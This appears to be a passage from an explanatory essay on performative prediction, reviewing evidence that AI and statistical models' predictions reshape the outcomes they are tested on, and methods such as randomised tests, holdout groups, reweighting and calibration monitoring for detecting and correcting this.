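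Once AI traders help to set the price, it is no longer an independent benchmark. Suppose an event has a 40% chance of happening. Human traders price it correctly, but an AI forecaster puts it at 60%. The human price has an expected Brier score of 0.24, and the AI forecast scores 0.28, which is worse. Now let traders who use the same AI enter the market:

| AI traders' weight in the price | Market price | Market's Brier score | AI forecaster's score | AI's gap to the market |
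|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.240 | 0.280 | 0.040 |
| Half | 50% | 0.250 | 0.280 | 0.030 |
| Nine-tenths | 58% | 0.272 | 0.280 | 0.008 |

The AI forecaster seems to have nearly caught up with the market because the market has got worse, while the forecaster hasn't improved at all. The forecast isn't self-confirming, because the event is no more likely than before. It could become self-confirming only if people reacted to the price in a way that affected the event, as depositors might if they saw a market on whether their bank would fail.

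Giving AI forecasters the market price creates another problem. Suppose an AI averages its own estimate of 60% with the current price. If traders who follow the AI have half the weight in setting the price, and the other traders' estimate is 40%, the price settles at about 47% and the AI's forecast at about 53%. The two figures look like separate sources, but they nearly agree partly because each is based on the other.

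No one seems to have measured either effect in a live prediction market. *TimeSeek* found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the sizes of the models' errors and the market's, but these could arise simply because some questions are hard for everyone. The closest evidence on AI traders comes from simulations. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten traders built on language models were all correct or all wrong more often than independent forecasters would be. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an estimate that ten such forecasters are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

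In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether AI had influenced people's forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. Three models' errors on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT launched, Spiro checked whether the crowd's forecasts had moved towards the models' by the following February. After allowing for movement towards the true answer, a gap of 10 percentage points between the crowd and the models was associated with a shift of only 0.2 points towards the models. The margin of error ranged from 0.3 points away from the models to 0.7 points towards them.

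This doesn't rule out an influence, since Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, and their combined forecast was much more accurate than any model's. Spiro used 2025 models to represent AI forecasts, but Metaculus users in early 2023 could have consulted only much weaker models, which may have given different answers.

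### Judgements that move towards the model

The clearest self-confirming effect comes from a laboratory experiment. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were more happy or more sad on average. Half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. They then trained an image classifier to predict these answers, and it labeled 65% of new sets "sad".

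The classifier exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When a model can't predict which answer a person will give, its best guess is the more common one. In an extreme case, the researchers trained a classifier on random labels, 53% of them "sad", and it predicted "sad" every time.

A new group of participants answered "sad" 49.9% of the time on their own. They then judged 300 more sets, and saw the classifier's answer after giving each of their own. When it disagreed with them, they kept their answer about two-thirds of the time. But their first answers, which they gave before seeing the classifier's, still drifted towards it, to 56.3% "sad" on average and 61.4% in the last block. As a prediction of what people would say, the unchanged classifier was about 15 points too high at the start and about 4 points too high at the end, because people's answers had moved towards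 it.

Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. Glickman and Sharot found that an accurate AI improved people's judgement, so their result depends on the AI being biased. The task probably made people easy to influence, since it is hard to be sure about 12 faces seen for only half a second. The researchers also didn't train another classifier on the new group's answers, so the experiment covers only one turn of the loop.

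Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, consider what happens over many turns. In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one AI all estimate the same quantity. The AI learns from the users' opinions and gives each one a weight of λ₁. The users give the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂, and treat it as independent evidence even though it is partly their own opinions coming back. Each unit of confidence among the users therefore returns as

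(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

units. If this is below 1, the echo fades and everybody approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the echo grows and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The researchers note that people tend to trust each opinion less as a group grows, and that fact-checking may also prevent lock-in.

They also used a small language model to simulate each of 100 people, who repeatedly consulted an AI "authority" that had learned its views from them. On one topic, opinions started in two camps and were tightly clustered after 200 rounds.

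Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with GPT models. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. They consider this consistent with a feedback loop, but in some cases variety increased over time, and they say that how the two tendencies interact remains an open problem. A new version might also attract different users or suit different tasks, which would change the messages without changing anyone's opinions. Even if opinions did converge, that wouldn't show that they had moved towards what the model said.

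### Which questions does the evidence answer?

The answer to all three questions is yes only in the experiment with faces. Elsewhere, there is strong evidence that people use AI, mixed evidence that it changes their behaviour, and little evidence that it makes predictions come true.

| Case | Do people use it? | Does it change what they do? | Do outcomes move towards the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
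| Signals from headlines | Investors use such models, but it is unclear how many trade on headlines this way | Possibly, but the largest fall in returns came before ChatGPT | Prices may adjust sooner, which would make the trading strategy fail |
| ChatGPT outages | Yes | Yes, retail volume falls by 5.6% without it | Perhaps for some minutes, followed by a reversal |
| Italy's ban | Yes | Yes, analysts issued fewer forecasts | Not tested |
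| AI traders and shared advice | Yes | Yes in simulations; not measured for Zhang's calls | Only in a simulation with false commentary |
| Forecasts and prediction markets | AI agents trade, but their share is unknown | No detectable effect on Metaculus by early 2023 | No measured case |
| Judging faces | Yes, by design | Yes | Yes, in the laboratory |
| Convergence of opinion | Yes | Suggestive evidence from WildChat | In simulations only |

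## How can one detect that a model has changed its own test data?

ChatGPT outages were useful to researchers because investors lost the tool at times unrelated to the market. People who run a bank's or a hospital's model rarely have interruptions like this to study. They usually see only that the model's accuracy has changed, which can have many causes. A hospital model's AUC may fall because doctors used it to save lives, because a new drug arrived, or because the model never suited that hospital's patients.

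Accuracy can also hold steady or improve while a model changes its data. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two popular drift detectors, which are programs that monitor a stream of data for changes. In the simulations, a model's predictions affected which cases arrived next. DDM, which monitors the model's error rate for increases, missed the effect in every scenario, because feedback doesn't always raise the error rate and here could even lower it. ADWIN, which monitors the cases themselves for changes, caught all but the weakest effects, but it would also have raised an alarm for changes the model didn't cause, such as those from a recession.

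### Comparing before with after

Suppose a bank's default rate rises from 12% to 20% in the year after it launches a model. If a recession would have raised the rate to 17% anyway, the model accounts for only three of the eight points. The bank could compare itself with a similar bank that didn't launch a model. If defaults there rose from 12% to 17%, the remaining three points are better evidence of the model's effect. But this assumes that the recession hit both banks equally and that the second bank's borrowers don't include people the first one turned away. It also helps if two possible causes begin at different times, as when McLean and Pontiff used the months between the end of a study's data and its publication.

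Adam and colleagues, who simulated false alarms turning into deaths, proposed checking whether a model's true positive rate (the share of real cases it catches) changes after deployment. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, tested this check on public datasets with simulated feedback added. It worked inconsistently, and especially badly when the model was accurate. In these simulations, only wrong predictions could change outcomes, and an accurate model makes few of them. Gower-Winter and Krempl had to rebuild the check from a written description, so the original may do somewhat better.

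Measuring performance separately for each group of cases can reveal changes that don't show up in an overall score. At the hospital where doctors withheld treatment, for example, the original model's Brier score stayed the same while its prediction for group B became wrong by 20 points. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method by Feng and colleagues that tracks performance within subgroups, but using it to explain why a subgroup's performance has changed requires strong causal assumptions.

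Some distortions don't show up as a change. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) points to an old example from medicine, where the result of a diagnostic test affects who gets a definitive examination such as a biopsy. Suppose 100 people have a disease and the test catches 60 of them. Doctors biopsy all 60, but only 4 of the 40 the test missed. The records then show that the test caught 60 of 64 cases, or 94%, and they will show the same next year. To find the real figure of 60%, doctors would have to examine a random sample of the people who tested negative.

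### Assigning predictions at random

It is tempting to compare people the model flagged with people it didn't. But the model flagged them because they were different, so their outcomes would differ even if nobody had seen the flags. Gower-Winter and Krempl's method, Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB), removes this difference by ignoring the model and tossing a coin:

1. Give each case a prediction of 0 or 1 at random, whatever its features.
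2. Let people act on the prediction, then record the outcome.
3. Compare the outcomes of the two groups with a standard test, such as the chi-squared test.
4. If a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, conclude that the predictions affect the outcomes.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also give a formula for the number of cases each group needs. If the outcome occurs at a rate of α₀ after a prediction of 0 and α₁ after a prediction of 1, then

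N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

where χ² is the test's cut-off, 3.841 at the 5% level. If p is the average of the two rates, this is the same as 2χ²p(1 − p)/(α₀ − α₁)², so halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of cases.

For rates of 30% and 40%, the formula gives about 175 cases per group. For 30% and 31%, it gives about 16,300. Gower-Winter and Krempl present these as the minimum for reliable detection, but they are too low for that. To derive the formula, they filled in a table with the outcomes each group would have on average, then found the N at which the test statistic equals the cut-off. Real results vary around the average, so with that many cases the statistic will fall short of the cut-off about half the time. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which takes about twice as many cases:

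| Outcome rates in the two groups | Cases per group from the formula | Cases per group for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 40% | 175 | 356 |
| 12% and 20% | 161 | 329 |
| 30% and 31% | 16,300 | 33,300 |

The middle row shows the invented bank at its ordinary and higher interest rates. The bank could probably detect its own effect with about 660 applicants, but it would have to charge half of them the higher rate for no reason.

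Some effects are too small to detect with the cases available. Gower-Winter and Krempl call these "regions of indistinguishability". A hospital with a death rate of around 35% that can randomise 1,000 patients per group will probably miss any effect smaller than about four percentage points. If it finds no effect, the model could still be causing three extra deaths per hundred patients.

Gower-Winter and Krempl tried OPAB on real data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had placed some of its recommendations at random on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated left and right as the two "predictions" and a click as the outcome. A position on a page isn't really a prediction, but they knew of no dataset collected to study this kind of feedback. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not detectably in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's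 section was tiny, and well under 1% of recommendations led to a click. For an effect of that size, the formula requires about 120,000 cases per group. In samples of 100,000, the test detected the effect 52% of the time, which is consistent with reading the formula as the sample size that gives about a 50% chance of detection.

OPAB compares only the two overall rates, so it can miss effects that cancel out, as a calibration check can. An example is a treatment that saves some patients and kills as many others. The method also can't be used until outcomes are known, which could take years for a loan. People may not react to random predictions as they would to real ones. A doctor who sees several healthy patients flagged as dying will stop trusting the flags, and the test will then understate the effect of a model that doctors believe.

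Labels are easier to test because hiding a model's suggestions from annotators harms nobody. A developer who suspects that annotators copy the suggestions can hide them from a randomly chosen half of the annotators. In the earlier example, where annotators copied 40% of their answers from a model that was right 80% of the time, the labels would agree with the model 88% of the time if annotators saw its suggestions and 80% if they didn't. About 330 labels per group would probably be enough to detect this difference. If some annotators in the group without suggestions secretly ask the same chatbot, the measured difference will be too small.

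### Adding a little noise

An engineer may want to find feedback without making completely random predictions. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a search engine that features results it predicts to be "newsy". Featured results get more clicks, and the model uses clicks as a sign of newsiness, so it features them even more. Engineers could switch off each feedback route in turn if they knew all of them, but they usually don't know them all in a large system where many models feed into each other.

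Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random number to each prediction and check whether the model's next prediction for the same item moves with it. Suppose that raising today's prediction by one unit raises tomorrow's by β. The random number has no connection with trends, news or anything else that affects tomorrow's prediction, so a regression of tomorrow's predictions on today's noise estimates β. The standard error of the estimate is about

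(standard deviation of the natural variation) / (standard deviation of the noise × √n)

where n is the number of predictions. With natural variation of 0.5, noise of 0.1 and 50,000 predictions, the standard error is 0.022, so a β of 0.05 would be just about detectable. An engineer who wants to halve the noise without losing precision needs four times as many predictions. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015), which describes the same method, mentions the cost on the other side: more noise makes feedback easier to measure but makes the published predictions worse.

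The pilot study used a real search-engine classifier, but the researchers added the feedback to its historical data themselves. Their method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump where the prediction changed from negative to positive, but they had specified where to look for the jump. Without such a hint, adding small noise to predictions reveals only the effects of small changes. If depositors ignore every forecast of bank failure below 50% and panic above it, changing a 30% forecast by two percentage points will show no effect, however many forecasts the regulator publishes.

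The method also measures the effect on the model's later predictions, not on outcomes. A bank's noise could push some borrowers into default without changing its next risk scores.

### The checkerboard test

A model's owner can test whether its predictions affect which cases arrive by alternating the predictions on a schedule and checking whether the mix of cases changes with them. Gower-Winter and colleagues call their version of this test CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. For example, a bank could approve every low-income applicant and refuse every high-income one for 1,000 applications, then do the opposite for the next 1,000. If approvals attract similar applicants, low earners will become more common during the first period and less common during the second. A recession might also bring in more low earners, but that increase wouldn't reverse whenever the bank changed its rule.

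In the actual method, the rule divides the values of one feature into bands, gives neighbouring bands opposite predictions, and swaps these predictions after each period. The program compares the first 100 cases in each period with the last 100 to measure how the share of cases changed where the rule's predictions were correct and where they were wrong. It then tests whether the two sets of changes differ.

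In simulations of 100,000 cases, longer periods made detection more likely because the feedback had more time to build up. Sudden outside changes interfered little with detection unless they happened more often than the swaps. Gradual changes also interfered little, but the researchers acknowledge that the method could give a wrong result if a cluster of cases drifts from one band to the next before a period ends.

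The test's false alarm rate is too high to call low, as the paper does. By design, chance alone should trigger the test about 1% of the time, but across the paper's experiments it went off in up to 20% of runs with no feedback. For self-defeating feedback, where a prediction makes similar cases rarer, it went off in 10% of runs with no effect, 4% with the weakest effect and 50% with an effect ten times stronger. An alarm is therefore weak evidence of feedback unless the effect is large.

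The method did very well on data about drinking water and loans, but failed completely on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. In all three cases the researchers had added the feedback artificially, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on feedback that arose naturally.

Detection also depends on timing. When the researchers sent even a quarter of the cases to a model with strong feedback of its own, detection dropped noticeably, because that model quickly brought the mix of cases to a stable state. A drift detector finds no change after that point, even though the model has already reshaped the data. The owner of a model that has been running for ten years may therefore have to change the model's predictions deliberately to find out how they affect the data.

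### Learning from ordinary records

Most organisations would prefer to use the records they already have. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang work out when this is possible. They assume that a prediction affects only the outcome of the person it concerns, and that people's features stay the same. The aim is to learn

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)]

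which is the average outcome Y for people with features x if someone sets their prediction to ŷ. The "do" distinguishes this from the average outcome among people who happened to get that prediction.

Most models always give the same prediction to people with the same features, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. Suppose a borrower's real risk of default is 0.6x + 0.4ŷ, where x is a measure of debt between 0 and 1 and ŷ is the prediction of the bank's model. If the model predicts ŷ = x, the records will show that people default at a rate of x. They would show the same rate if the risk depended only on debt or only on the prediction, so more records of the same kind won't help to tell these explanations apart.

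Records can reveal the effect if the predictions contain some randomness, such as noise that a company might already add to protect people's privacy. The records then include similar people who received different predictions, but they support conclusions only about predictions that such people had some chance of receiving.

A model's effect can also be detected when its predictions depend on an input in a more complicated way than the input itself affects outcomes. Suppose the bank's model predicts x² + x for a borrower with debt x, and outcomes follow 0.5x² + 0.8x. If debt itself has only a linear effect on outcomes, the x² term must come from the prediction. The prediction's effect is then 0.5, and debt's own effect is 0.3. But if debt's own effect is curved, the same records are consistent with a prediction that has no effect. The method therefore requires knowing the shape of debt's own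 effect, which the bank built its model to discover.

Categories provide more convincing evidence, because people just either side of a boundary are nearly identical but get different labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes how Wisconsin's dropout system put pupils into low, moderate and high risk categories, which let Perdomo, Britton and colleagues compare pupils near a boundary. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* reports that the system had not improved outcomes for pupils labelled high risk. This slightly overstates the result, because the comparison did not rule out a small benefit. The comparison also provides little evidence about pupils far from the boundary, including those most likely to drop out.

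Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang checked their conditions with census data on income, to which they added simulated effects of predictions. They fitted a second model that used the original model's prediction as an extra feature and tested it on data from a different original model. When the original predictions were a fixed linear function of the features, the extra feature made the second model worse, because it attributed the outcome entirely to the predictions. With even a little random noise, a more complex original model or rounded predictions, the second model did about as well as one trained on the new data. The results are encouraging, but the researchers generated data that satisfied their assumptions, and a bank can't check most of those assumptions from its own records.

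All of these methods require saved predictions, which Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang point out are rarely included in benchmark datasets. Saving each prediction with its date, the model's version and whether anyone saw it would take few resources, and later researchers can't start without that record.

In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) model how people's consumption changes over time. Under certain assumptions, this lets them estimate a digital platform's effect even if the platform makes no random choices. Fybish and Susnjak warn that other influences on consumption can still bias an estimate from observational data.

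### Experiments by outsiders

A regulator or academic usually can't change a company's model or see its logs. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of a company's influence that an outsider can estimate. If U is a group of people and F is the set of things the company could do, its performative power is

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

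Here z(u) is person u's data now, such as the links they click, and z_f(u) is what their data would be if the company took action f. "Dist" is the distance between the two, and "sup" means the largest value over all possible actions (strictly, the smallest number that none of the values exceeds). In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's traffic example, a navigation service's power is how far it could shift traffic by changing its published predictions.

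An outsider who measures the effect of any one action has a lower bound on the company's power, because the company's most effective action must have at least as large an effect. Hardt and colleagues also show that when power is low, the data barely depend on which model the company uses, so the model that does best on current records will be close to the best in use. But a tester would need an upper bound on power to show that a held-out test is safe, so an experiment with one or two actions can show that a company has enough influence to distort its tests, but not that it has too little.

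Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this influence for search engines in *An Engine Not a Camera*. Their motive was a case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. They built a browser extension, Powermeter, that rearranged search pages on participants' own computers, so they didn't need Google's permission or code.

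For each search, the extension chose an arrangement at random. It might leave the page unchanged, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. It hid the page while it worked, for about 40 milliseconds, and showed the same arrangement if the person repeated the search. Over five months it recorded about 57,000 searches by 85 people, nearly all of them on Google.

Moving the first result down one place cut its clicks by about 44%, from 43% of searches to 24%. (The figure in the paper's introduction is 42%.) Moving it down two places cut clicks by more than half. On the small share of searches with a shopping box, the first result got 66% fewer clicks when it was one place lower on a page with the box and advertisements than when it came first with neither above it.

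In every arrangement, the result at the top got the most clicks on average. If Google had ranked its second or third result first, the clicks would have seemed to confirm that ranking too. Relevance still mattered, because Google's first choice got more clicks at the top than the other results did there. But we can't separate the effect of relevance from that of position using clicks recorded under any single ranking.

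The participants were people the researchers knew or contacted by email, so they weren't a representative sample. The size of the effect is still credible, because the Commission reported in its decision a similar loss from a two-place drop in the United Kingdom. The experiment also assumes that a rearranged page doesn't affect how someone treats the next search, which is more plausible when the changes are small. A Bing experiment in the Commission's case ended after one week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

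### Who bears the cost?

Random predictions about who will die or repay a loan are much harder to justify than Powermeter's experiment, whose participants had agreed to take part and risked at most a slightly less useful search page. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang note that lending rules currently prevent banks from assigning interest rates at random. The checkerboard test requires its users to misclassify some cases on purpose. Fybish and Susnjak discuss keeping some patients' care free of a model's influence as a source of unbiased data, but even this may deny those patients useful care.

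The harm from randomising predictions depends on which cases the tester chooses. A hospital could randomise the flag only for patients close to the model's threshold, whom a slightly different model would have flagged differently. This is safer than giving random predictions to everyone, but it takes longer and measures the effect only for borderline patients.

Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that if an effect is too subtle for any acceptable experiment to detect, it may be wrong to deploy the model at all. That seems too strict for a film recommender but reasonable for end-of-life care. Skipping the experiment is also risky, because a hospital that installs an untested model for everyone exposes more patients to any harm and has no comparison group to reveal it.

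### Effects that reach the comparison group

The methods so far mostly compare people who got different predictions. This can fail badly when the prediction shown to one person affects someone else. Suppose a popular chatbot's advice to sell a share would lower its price by 4% if every user saw it. A researcher randomly shows the advice to half of them, and the price falls by 2%. Both halves hold the same share at the same price, so their returns are identical and comparing them shows no effect.

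An experiment on individuals can also overstate a model's effect. If a navigation service tells 1 driver in 100 about a quiet road, those drivers get home sooner than the rest, but if it tells everyone, the road fills up and the advantage disappears.

Statisticians call this interference. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, the problem appears as an inequality:

E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(Ŷᵢ = f_new(x))]

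The left side is person i's average outcome if everyone gets the new model f_new, and the right side is the outcome if only person i's prediction changes. Held-out tests after a full launch depend on the left side, but an experiment that changes one person's prediction at a time measures the right side.

Ordinary records sometimes capture effects that an experiment on isolated individuals would miss. If friends tend to have similar features, they also tend to get similar predictions, so records from a full launch will include some of the influence friends have on each other. Powermeter also missed an effect of a full launch. It changed pages for only 85 people, so it couldn't measure how website owners would rewrite their pages if Google changed its ranking for everyone.

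The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups, such as schools, towns or markets, so that people who affect each other get the same treatment. This is expensive because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes anyway. If each group has m members and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the number of people needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Detecting a difference between 30% and 40% takes about 356 people per arm when a researcher randomises individuals. If the researcher instead randomises whole schools of 100 pupils, and outcomes within a school have a correlation of 0.05, it takes about 2,100 pupils, or 22 schools, per arm.

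A researcher can learn more by varying how many people in each town see a prediction. Suppose a tenth of depositors see a forecast of bank failure in some towns and half see it in others. If depositors who never saw the forecast withdraw more money in the second set of towns, its effect is spreading through other people. This would also show whether the effect grows faster than the audience, as it did in the earlier example of the regulator. But the method requires groups that are fairly separate, and shares in a stock market aren't. If a chatbot stopped giving advice on a random selection of shares, investors might move their money into the others.

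Natural experiments can help when researchers can't run a controlled one. An outage or a national ban takes a model away from many people at once, so comparing data with and without the model includes effects that occur through changes in prices. But an outage of a few hours can't reveal changes that take years, such as people picking up a chatbot's vocabulary or coming to share its opinions. Changes in a shared language are especially hard to detect because there is only one English-speaking internet. Researchers could compare languages in which chatbots arrived at different times, but English words and ideas would already have crossed into most of them.

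## How can a distorted score be corrected, or a clean test kept?

Finding out that a model has changed its test data doesn't settle what its score should have been, because people want different things from a score. In the earlier example of two hospitals, a model correctly put group B's risk of death at 50%. Doctors at one hospital then withheld treatment from the group, and doctors at the other gave it better care. Three reasonable questions about this model have different answers:

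| | Doctors withhold treatment | Doctors give better care |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong would the prediction for group B be if nobody acted on it? | Not at all | Not at all |
| How wrong is it in present use? | 20 points too low | 20 points too high |
| What has using the model done? | 200 more deaths | 200 fewer deaths |

A doctor deciding who needs treatment wants predictions that are accurate in the first sense. A manager planning next month's beds wants accuracy in the second sense, which an ordinary held-out test on current records measures. Anyone deciding whether to keep the model needs the third.

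"If nobody acted" is also ambiguous. It can mean that doctors treat patients as they would without the model, or that they treat nobody. Suppose that in a group of patients, 40% die without a drug and 10% die with it, and that doctors without the model would give it to half of them. The death rate is then 25% under usual care and 40% with no treatment. A model that predicts 40% is correct for no treatment but 15 points too high for usual care.

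### Holding some cases back

The most direct way to remove a model's influence from its test data is to withhold the model from some cases chosen at random. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a hospital could do this. The hospital calculates no score for patients in the holdout group, and doctors give them the usual care. The developers then train the next version of the model on these patients' records alone. They can also test it on such records to measure its accuracy under usual care. Patients who were scored but not treated can't be used instead, because doctors had reasons for not treating them.

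A bank can do something similar by lending to a few applicants it would normally refuse. In the earlier example, nobody knew whether the riskiest 1,000 applicants would default at the predicted rate of 40% or at only 5%. Lending to 100 of them at random would show which, though the bank would have to accept about 40 defaults if the prediction was right.

A larger holdback group makes the next model more accurate but leaves more people without the current one. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

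k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

where N is the number of people, n is the number held back, k₁ is the average cost for someone without a score, and k₂(n) is the average cost for someone whose score comes from a model trained on n cases. If k₂(n) falls towards a minimum c as c + a/n, the best size is √(aN/(k₁ − c)). A population four times as large then needs a holdback group only twice as large.

The researchers applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Using published figures and partly synthetic data, they estimated that a health service with 400,000 pregnancies over five years should withhold scores from about 10,300 of them, or 2.6%. A second method gave about 13,300, but the expected number of cases was almost the same, so the exact size matters little. Their figures imply that the group of 10,300 would have very roughly 15 to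 30 more cases of pre-eclampsia than if its members had received scores.

A holdback group can fail if doctors learn patterns from the model's scores and apply them to patients without scores. A doctor who has seen hundreds of high scores for women with a certain ultrasound result may start giving aspirin to all women with that result. Assigning whole hospitals to the holdback group reduces this problem, but a few hospitals may not represent the rest.

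Asking for volunteers has a similar drawback. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out that volunteers are seldom typical patients, so a model trained on them may be less accurate for everyone else. A random group avoids this bias, but its members go without a useful score and haven't agreed to that. The researchers think informed consent may be ethically necessary, even though British law doesn't necessarily require it for using patients' records to train a model.

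Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that giving every patient a score can be unethical, because every later patient would then get a less accurate one. This argument is persuasive when usual care is nearly as good as care guided by the model. It is much less persuasive for an alarm that prevents deaths within hours, and the researchers accept that in some settings it would be wrong to withhold the score from even one patient.

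### Reweighting the records

A hospital that can't keep a holdout group may still be able to estimate patients' risk without treatment from its records. Suppose its model predicts a 40% risk of a heart attack for each of 1,000 patients. Doctors treat 800 of them, and 20% of those have a heart attack, compared with 40% of the 200 untreated patients. That makes 160 + 80 = 240 heart attacks, a rate of 24%, so the model appears to exaggerate the risk.

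Inverse probability weighting uses untreated patients to represent similar patients who received treatment. One patient in five went untreated, so each untreated patient counts five times. Their 80 heart attacks become 400 among 1,000 patients, or 40%, as the model predicted.

In this example, looking only at the untreated patients gives the same answer, but it doesn't when doctors treat some kinds of patient more often than others. Suppose half the 1,000 patients are old, with an untreated risk of 60%, and half are young, with an untreated risk of 20%. Doctors leave 50 of the old and 150 of the young untreated. Thirty people in each untreated group have a heart attack, which makes 60 out of 200, or 30%. To correct this, the hospital counts each untreated old patient 10 times and each untreated young patient 3⅓ times. The weighted total is 300 + 100 = 400 heart attacks out of 1,000 patients,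 which is again 40%.

In *Prediction under interventions*, Keogh and van Geloven (2023) extend the method to treatments that can start at any time. They follow each patient only while the patient keeps to the treatment plan that the prediction assumes, such as "never treated". Each patient still being followed is weighted by 1 divided by the probability of having kept to the plan so far. If a patient has a 90% chance of staying untreated at each monthly visit, the chance of staying untreated for a year is 0.9¹², or 28%, so a patient who stays untreated that long counts as about 3.5 patients. The same weights can correct calibration, the AUC and the Brier score. They applied the method to liver transplants, where predicted risks help decide who gets an organ.

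The weights are valid only under certain conditions:

- Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, whether someone got treatment must be unrelated to what would have happened without it. If the hospital in the example hadn't recorded age, it would have counted every untreated patient five times and got 30%.
- Every kind of patient must have some chance of going untreated. If doctors treat everyone, there is nobody to count.
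- The hospital must estimate these chances correctly.
- An untreated patient's recorded outcome must be the one they would have had under the plan.

Weighting becomes unreliable well before doctors treat everyone. If only two of the 1,000 patients go untreated, each counts 500 times, and the estimated risk can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This problem especially affects good models, because doctors who trust a model may treat nearly everyone it flags.

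Another method is to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients without treatment. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) does this for statins, by calculating how long each patient would have gone without a cardiovascular event if they had never started the drug. In the heart attack example, if trials showed that the treatment halves the risk, the 160 heart attacks among treated patients would have been 320 without it. Adding the 80 among untreated patients gives 400, or 40% again. This works even if doctors treat everyone, but only if the estimate of the treatment effect is right. If the hospital wrongly assumed that treatment cuts the risk by a third, it would get 32%.

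### Monitoring a model while doctors act on it

A hospital also needs to notice when a once-accurate model becomes inaccurate. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, do this by following only the patients who got standard care and no extra treatment. These patients are mostly low-risk, so the model's AUC among them may differ from its AUC among all patients. The researchers monitor calibration instead, because if treatment decisions depend only on the prediction, untreated patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the event as often as all patients with that prediction would without treatment.

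They use a cumulative-sum chart, a tool that factories have long used for quality control. In its simplest form, the chart adds up the differences between outcomes and predictions. Let yᵢ be 1 if patient i has the event and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the predicted risk. After patient t, the chart shows

C(t) = max over τ of |Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)|, summed from patient τ to patient t

If the predictions are right, the differences between outcomes and predicted risks tend to cancel out. If patients with a predicted risk of 20% start having the event 30% of the time, the sum of these differences grows by about 0.1 per patient, reaching about 10 after 100 patients. Chance alone would typically move it by about 4. The chart uses the largest sum over all starting points τ, so that earlier errors in the other direction don't hide a new problem. It raises an alarm when this sum passes a limit, which the researchers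 set by simulating what would happen if nothing had changed.

The method can also work when doctors use information that the hospital doesn't record, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose untreated patients are always five points less likely to have the event than other patients with the same prediction. If everyone's risk rises by ten points, so does the risk among untreated patients. But if doctors change how they choose whom to treat at the same time, the two changes can partly cancel out. In a simulation of this worst case, the method's power to detect the problem fell by 30%.

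Doctors' trust in the model can also delay an alarm. If a model's errors are worst for high-risk patients and doctors treat nearly all of those patients, few who would reveal the problem remain in the data.

The researchers tried the chart on records of 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They trained the model on cases up to May 2019 and began monitoring that December. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested the change had started that May. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed who was having surgery, so the chart could show that something had changed but not why. Doctors hadn't used this model, so the test included no feedback from it.

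It matters a great deal what is monitored. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that doctors can arrange follow-up appointments. As with the blood-pressure warnings described earlier, a simple monitor could raise an alarm just because the appointments worked.

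A hospital could check a model against three standards. The first is whether enough of the model's "will return" and "won't return" predictions are right on average, after correcting for treatment. The second applies the same check to particular groups of patients. The third is whether the predicted risks are too extreme for any group. The hospital can check each standard with either ordinary records or data from patients whose follow-up it assigns partly at random, which gives six methods.

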